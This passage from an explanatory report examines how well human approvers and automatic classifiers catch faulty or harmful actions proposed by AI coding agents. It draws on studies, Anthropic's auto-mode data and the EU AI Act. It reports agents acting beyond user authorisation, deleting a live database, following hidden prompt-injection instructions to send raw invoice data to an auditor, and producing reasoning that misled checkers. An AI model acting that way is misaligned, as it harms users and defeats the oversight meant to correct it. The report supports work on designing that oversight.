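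Repeated checking may also help people understand code. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that programmers who repeatedly verified code from GitHub Copilot tended to understand it better, though this may be because stronger programmers are more likely to verify. The paper recommends a routine of repeated checks but presents it as a hypothesis.

A team could also require approvers to answer questions about a change before merging it. AI models can write such questions quickly. For *VibeJam* (2026), researchers used one to write 27 questions about websites that people had built with an agent, and found no factual errors in the questions. Users scored 76% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better on questions about the website's features (87.5%) than on questions about which JavaScript functions were in the code (62.5%).

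These scores show that the questions can reveal gaps, but not that answering them prevents false approvals. Much depends on what the questions cover. Someone could correctly name every function in the delivery code without noticing the faulty key, while a question about the price of a second, heavier parcel would expose it. When Kazemitabaar and colleagues had students answer AI-written questions about parts of a program, one student said that doing so "did not help [them] understand the code as a whole".

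### Looking for an input that breaks the change

An approver can also assume that the change is faulty and spend a few minutes trying to prove it. One way is to change one condition at a time. For the delivery cache, the approver would keep the postcode and change the weight, then keep the parcel and change the courier's price. For the command that deletes the build folder, they would ask what contents would make the deletion harmful, then look for them in the folder.

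Asking approvers to search for a counterexample addresses the habit of testing only what the change is supposed to do. It can raise accuracy directly, because a successful search finds the fault. In the think-aloud sessions by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers who tried a counterexample usually already suspected that the assertion was wrong. Routinely searching for counterexamples might therefore help most with code that looks fine.

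Nobody appears to have randomly assigned approvers to search for a breaking input, so the benefit and the time it takes are unknown. In a related study, Kazemitabaar and colleagues planted errors in AI-written code and had students find and fix them. These students reported more frustration than those who simply received the code (72.7 out of 100, compared with 46.7), and several found the planted errors confusing. Unlike these students, approvers may have no error to find. Approvers who try only easy inputs and find nothing can also become too confident.

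### Smaller and simpler changes

Other remedies reduce how much an approver has to understand. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. Asking for smaller diffs is a sensible response, but the survey did not test whether they help reviewers catch more faults.

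The evidence that simpler code helps people understand it is also indirect. Among the 27 agent users in *(Im)Paired Programming*, those whose JavaScript files had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments scored higher on comprehension. The researchers did not assign anyone simpler code, and students who understood the task better may have asked for less code. One student found that comments showed where to add new features, but the code as a whole was still hard to understand without a full review.

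Splitting a change also has drawbacks. Ten small diffs need ten approvals, which gives approvers more chances to become habituated, and there may be no single diff that shows how the parts work together. A short diff can also be hard to judge. The one that set the new retry limit changed only one number.

### Previews of what an action will do

A preview can give an approver facts that can't be worked out from the command alone. For example, if an agent proposed deleting a build folder that also held last year's invoices, a list of the files would show them to the approver before they were deleted. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all the students in the study were dissatisfied that an agent had sent an email without showing it to them first. The paper recommends previews before irreversible actions, but warns that they add delay and may be impractical when each step depends on the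 result of the previous one.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested previews for actions that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

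Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions. Twenty people used each of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
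| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the fall in harmful approvals came with the extra facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced them by a further 7.9 points compared with the full log, after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With either display, people approved 7 of 30 breaches that depended on several earlier steps. The display with the consequence took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, which would add 14 minutes to a session with 50 prompts.

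Hossain and colleagues also report that confidence was better calibrated, because the Brier score improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the stated consequence. But this score also improves when people are right more often, even if they are no better at telling which of their decisions are wrong. People who always gave their group's accuracy as their confidence would have scored 0.217 with the short description and 0.155 with the stated consequence, which is nearly the same improvement. The scores are therefore good evidence that people made better decisions, but weak evidence that they were better at judging those decisions.

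Previews may also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. It is still unclear whether that confidence leads to worse decisions. The risk is greatest when the preview is wrong or incomplete. In a separate test, the monitoring program that finds consequences for the preview missed 13 of 120 breaches. Hossain and colleagues want to test whether people notice deliberately faulty summaries.

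### Evidence from the agent's record

Reviewers could also use the record of what the agent read, changed and ran. Estes and colleagues took from earlier research seven kinds of information that reviewers look for, added four that matter especially for agents' changes, and rated how well the record could supply each.

The record directly shows which agent, model and instructions produced the change. It can't show whether the review needs someone with specialist knowledge. It provides partial answers to most of the other questions, including why the agent made the change, whether it was necessary, which alternatives the agent abandoned, what else the change might affect and how the agent checked it.

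The reviewer still has to interpret a partial answer. In the gift-card fix, the agent changed a shared function that rounds prices. The record could show that the agent never searched for other code that uses this function. That would be a reason to check the invoices, but it wouldn't show whether they are now wrong. The record could also show that the agent wrote the passing test itself, or changed a test between two runs.

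Estes and colleagues propose a short summary in which every item points to a step in the record. The summary would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation, separate from what the tools recorded. They cite research in which an agent's reasoning misled AI systems that were checking its code, and such reasoning might also mislead people. The summary would also have to leave out passwords and other private details. Nobody has tested it with human reviewers, so its effects on accuracy, confidence and reviewing time are unknown.

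### Fewer prompts and different reviewers

Asking for approval less often might reduce habituation if the remaining requests deserve attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous.

It is hard to know in advance which requests to drop. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules beforehand stopped fewer unwanted actions than people who decided every case. Yan also describes Janus, a system whose permission assistant turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. For instance, a rule that always lets the agent delete the build folder becomes unsafe if someone stores invoices there. Dropping requests saves time, but it improves oversight only if people use that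 time to check the remaining requests.

Yu and colleagues propose three precautions for code review but did not test any of them. The first is to rotate reviewers so that no one person handles too many agents' changes. A new reviewer may be more alert but know less about the code and need longer to review it.

The second way is to reinspect long runs of approvals. This would often flag careful people, since a reviewer who rightly approves nine changes in ten has about a one in three chance of approving all of the next ten. The third way is to show reviewers how their approval rate has changed and which defects were found later. They could then see which approvals were mistakes, but their confidence may not become more accurate. When Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers feedback, the programmers' confidence hardly changed.

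### Limits and undo

Limiting what agents can do and making their changes reversible reduce the damage from a mistaken approval, but don't affect how well the approver understands the proposal. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents whose actions people can restrict, observe or reverse. Just over half of the developers already restricted what agents could access.

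Hossain and colleagues tested letting their monitoring program block actions that broke the user's instructions or that it could not assess. Out of 120 attack runs per AI model, the number in which harm occurred fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the program's record of events was incomplete, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell further, to 76.7%.

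An undo feature can reduce losses more than a moderate improvement in approvers' accuracy. Suppose every harmful action does the same amount of damage. Reducing the share that people approve from 32.5% to 24.2%, as in the preview experiment, would cut the expected loss by about a quarter. An undo feature that reverses 90% of the damage would cut it by 90%, even if people approved just as many harmful actions.

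But undoing a mistake depends on someone noticing it in time, and some harm, such as a leaked password, is irreversible. The means of recovery also has to survive the action, unlike the backups Grigorev was counting on. A team can check that recovery works by deleting a test copy and restoring it, without the approver having to foresee every way a command could go wrong.

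## How much protection an approval gives

How much a team needs limits and backups depends on how many faulty changes get past its approvers. To work this out, the team needs to know what share of proposed changes are faulty (f), what share of the faulty ones approvers let through (a), and what share of the sound ones they let through (s). The share of approved changes that are faulty is then:

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × s)

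In a small laboratory task run by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers accepted 51% of incorrect assertions and 74% of correct ones. If reviewers approved changes proposed by agents at the same rates, and 50 of 1,000 changes were faulty, they would approve about 25 faulty changes and 703 sound ones. The faulty share would fall from 5% of the proposed changes to about 3.5% of the approved ones. These figures only illustrate the calculation, because the 5% is invented and the approval rates come from a small laboratory task.

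Approvers halve the number of faulty changes, but the faulty share of approved changes falls by less than a third because they also reject 247 sound changes, about ten for every faulty one they stop. If developers resubmit the rejected sound changes until someone approves them, and repair the rejected faulty ones, about 25 of the final 1,000 changes are faulty, or 2.5%. If an approver accepts sound and faulty changes at the same rate, the faulty share stays at 5% no matter how many changes they reject.

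The approval rate for faulty changes varies widely between experiments. When Hossain and colleagues described the consequence of each action, people approved 24% of the harmful ones. At that rate, 12 of 50 faulty changes would go through. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, a rate that would let 43 of the 50 through.

### What overconfidence adds to error

Suppose the team believes its approvers catch 90% of faulty changes. Out of 50 faulty changes, it expects 5 to get through, but about 25 do. The belief affects what the team does about the other 20 but doesn't cause them, since a team that knew how inaccurate its approvers were would start with the same 25.

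Suppose each faulty change that goes live costs the shop £2,000. Releasing every change to a few customers first would halve the losses but cost £20,000 in extra work. The real loss is about £50,000, so a gradual release would save about £25,000 and be worth doing. But the team expects to lose only £10,000, so it would estimate the saving at £5,000 and decide that a gradual release isn't worth the cost.

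Experience may not correct a team's belief that only five faults got through approval when 25 did. If only one fault in five is ever discovered, the team hears about five, as it expected, and has no reason to suspect that there were another 20.

Sending a change to a second reviewer whenever the first feels unsure works well only if reviewers are less confident when they are wrong. The programmers who judged assertions were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The table shows how much the link between confidence and accuracy matters, assuming that the second reviewer misses 51% of the faults they see, regardless of what the first reviewer missed.

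| Approvals that get a second review | Second reviews | Faulty changes that still go through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.5 |
| The least confident fifth, if confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 146 | 23.0 |
| The least confident fifth, if it contains 80% of the faulty approvals | 146 | 15.5 |
| All | 729 | 13.0 |

When approvers' confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, reviewing the least confident fifth of approvals catches no more faults than reviewing a random fifth. The team does 146 extra reviews and stops two or three faults.

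### When reviewers miss the same faults

Reviewing every change more than once takes more work, and its value depends on whether reviewers make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 51% of faults independently, all three miss the same fault 13% of the time (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51), so six or seven of the 50 faulty changes go through. The share missed is higher if reviewers tend to miss the same faults, and reaches 51% if the second and third catch nothing the first missed. Requiring three approvals also holds up sound changes. If each reviewer independently accepts 74% of them, all three accept only about 40%.

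Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same fault, because some faults are hard for almost everyone. For the five functions that Kaufman and colleagues singled out, the share of programmers who accepted the incorrect assertion was 90%, 82%, 40%, 25% and 18%, an average of 51%. At these rates, three programmers working separately would all accept the hardest fault 73% of the time and the easiest less than 1% of the time. Averaged over the five, all three would accept the fault 27% of the time, about twice the 13% expected if the faults were equally difficult. The five include extreme cases, so the effect would probably be smaller across all 26 functions.

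People and automatic checks can also miss the same things. Anthropic gave the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment to auto mode's classifier, the AI model that reviews actions. The classifier blocked 937 and allowed 116. The testers had refused 137 of the blocked commands (15%) but only 6 of the allowed ones (5%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Blocking a command whenever either the testers or the classifier objected would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

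A second check is more useful when it relies on different information from the first. Three people who read only the diff for the shop's new retry limit will probably all miss the danger. Someone who switches off the rates service in a test system and counts the requests could find it, even if they read code no better than the other three.

### Why a person may have to decide

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, by Wang, Li and Tian, addresses why a team should keep approvers who miss so much. It examines 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in real use and 26 security add-ons. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 systems asked people to approve actions as they came up. None of the 21 used a method popular with researchers, in which a model checks each action against the user's original request.

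They mainly argue that a request rarely contains everything needed to judge an action. "Fix this bug" leaves open whether the agent may alter a shared function that rounds prices. A more capable model may guess better, but it can't supply a fact or preference that nobody has recorded. For example, only a colleague might know that the build folder holds the only copy of last year's invoices. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker's hidden instructions may mislead the checking model as well as the agent. A person who approves an action, or writes a rule such as "only read files in this project", states their wishes directly, so no model has to infer them.

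This is a strong argument for asking people what they intend, but a weaker one for relying on them to foresee effects. Alexey Grigorev wanted to keep his live database and still agreed to the command that deleted it. Approval also doesn't always show what someone wants. When Yan's participants set rules in advance, 148 actions beyond the task went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt. Some may have welcomed the extra help, but the others could have refused.

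Wang and colleagues also argue from industry practice, saying that no system in use relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Practice has since moved towards automatic decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a preview for one type of subscription, and by August the company was making it the default on most plans. Users can still set their own rules, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. But the widespread use of permission prompts in April is no longer good evidence that companies consider them essential.

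Approval also makes someone responsible for a change. If the delivery cache overcharges customers, Priya's colleagues can ask her what she checked and why she was satisfied. Her answer may help them repair the damage and improve the next review. Knowing she will have to answer for the change may also make her more careful, though she may still lack the information she needs to catch a mistake.

### How an approval can mislead an organisation

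A weak check can do harm if people rely on it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used in public decisions. Green concluded that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies call for, so the policies give a false sense of security. This makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

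The second flaw can make an ineffective check worse than none. In the example of 1,000 changes, approval reduces the number of faults that go live from 50 to about 25. Suppose the team feels so reassured that it lets agents make four times as many changes. Approvers then let through about 100 of the 200 faulty ones, twice the 50 that would have gone live if the team had released the original 1,000 without review. The team also gets more work done, so the larger number may be acceptable, but it should know the real figures when it decides.

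Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Software teams are only partly comparable to governments, because they can often test a change on a few customers and reverse it, whereas someone wrongly refused a benefit may suffer for months. But both are tempted to add an approval button without finding out whether anyone uses it well, because adding the button takes less work. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, and argues that the assumption behind it needs closer scrutiny.

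Reports of accidents involving agents give some support to this view. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents into 12 types of failure and concludes that approval checkpoints would miss some of them. All 12 types occurred with both more and less autonomous agents, though the damage differed in how it spread and how easily it could be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems.

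Such collections can't show how often approval works, because a harmful command that someone refuses rarely becomes an incident report. The 80 cases are also weak evidence of how well people judge prompts, since nobody was judging prompts in those cases. They are better evidence that frequent prompts lead people to switch them off, so a team that relies on approval may be running commands that nobody approved.

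### Saving approval for consequential actions

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automatic check is often no check, which Anthropic gives as one of its reasons for automating most approvals.

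Anthropic also argues that its classifier is more accurate than a typical user. Besides the experiment with paid testers, the company examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents working for longer.

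The classifier did worse on an earlier, harder test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Wang and colleagues predict this kind of mistake when a model has to infer a person's wishes.

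Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that the classifier can replace a careful approver. It wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One advantage the classifier has over a person reading a prompt is that it doesn't see the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

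A team could use such a classifier to choose which actions people review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught 83% of the actions that went too far and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, it would stop about 17 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. About three in ten of those 57 would be harmful, compared with one in 500 among all the actions. A person could spend five minutes on each of the 57 in less than five hours, while spending five seconds on each of the 10,000 would take almost fourteen. But the person would never see about three of the harmful actions.

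Wang and colleagues also favour asking people about risky actions and letting routine ones through. They cite RTBAS, a system that works this way. In controlled experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. They compare the task to improving browser security warnings, which many people once ignored. More people heeded the warnings after researchers simplified the wording, showed fewer of them and made the safe choice automatic.

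*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of security agents, accepts full autonomy for low-risk analysis and isolated tests but says that work on real systems often requires approval. Only 5% of the workflows it covers had a person in the loop, and another 8% had a person supervising from outside the loop.

This approach depends on recognising risk in advance. A filter based on the type of action might never send the new retry limit for review, so a team would still need gradual releases and a way to undo changes that looked too minor to check.

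### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a safeguard and also recognises that overseers may trust a system too much. Its Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also supply them in a way that enables overseers to:

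- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Article 14 requires that overseers be given the means to understand the AI system, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch, or require anyone to test whether they understand as much as they think.

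The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Separate verification prevents the second person from following the first, but it helps less if both look at the same blurred photograph, because they may make the same mistake.

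Legal researchers doubt that the awareness requirement will be easy to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. An approver with two hundred requests to clear in a morning may know about automation bias and still not have time to review each one carefully. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily show whether oversight is effective. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a stop button exists than to confirm that someone would press it at the right moment.

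Most coding agents probably fall outside Article 14 because they aren't high-risk systems. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* page, a system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as certain machinery or medical devices. It can also be high-risk because people will use it for a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and education. Writing software is not one of these areas.

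Even AI that works on important computer systems isn't automatically high-risk. In draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but one that predicts network load or manages trouble tickets is not. By that reasoning, an agent that edits the shop's retry limit would not be high-risk either. If a developer uses a coding agent to build a high-risk system, Article 14 applies to the finished system, but that doesn't make the coding agent high-risk.

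The requirement is not yet in force for any high-risk system. It was due to apply to systems in the eight sensitive areas from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

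### What a developer should measure

Before counting approval as a safeguard, a developer should find out how many faulty changes the approvers catch. The most direct way is to plant faulty changes among the agent's ordinary proposals, using ones like those that caused past incidents, such as a cache that ignores weight or a setting that widens access. Someone has to make sure that an approved fault never goes live, as Anthropic did with the dangerous commands in its experiment.

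The test should take place under a normal workload. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they adjust their scrutiny to the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. A test held during a quiet period, with approvers warned to expect faults, would therefore overstate how well they usually catch them. The test should include planted faults in code, settings and commands, some of them late in long sessions, when approvers' attention may have faded.

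Planted faults also need to be rare, since people will look harder if every third change is broken. If one in every 50 changes has a planted fault, a team needs 1,500 reviews to collect 30 results. If approvers catch 27 of the 30, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%. A cautious team would plan for about 73%, which means approvers would miss 13 or 14 of the 50 faulty changes in the earlier example instead of five.

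The team has to record how many sound changes approvers reject as well as the detection rate, because an approver who rejects everything catches every fault. To estimate how many faulty changes agents propose, the team can have experts examine a random sample in depth. Approvers should say how confident they are in each decision before they learn whether it was right, so that the team can check whether their doubts are a reliable way to choose changes for a second review.

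The developer should also count the faults that approvers catch and the other checks miss. If approvers find 60% of planted faults but the automatic tests already catch all of those, the approvers prevent no additional faults from going live. Reviews that find only 20% may still be well worth the time if those faults are misunderstandings that no test covers. The share of faults that approvers find and the number that only they find can both change when the team adopts a new agent or model, because a better agent may make fewer of the mistakes that approvers have learned to spot.
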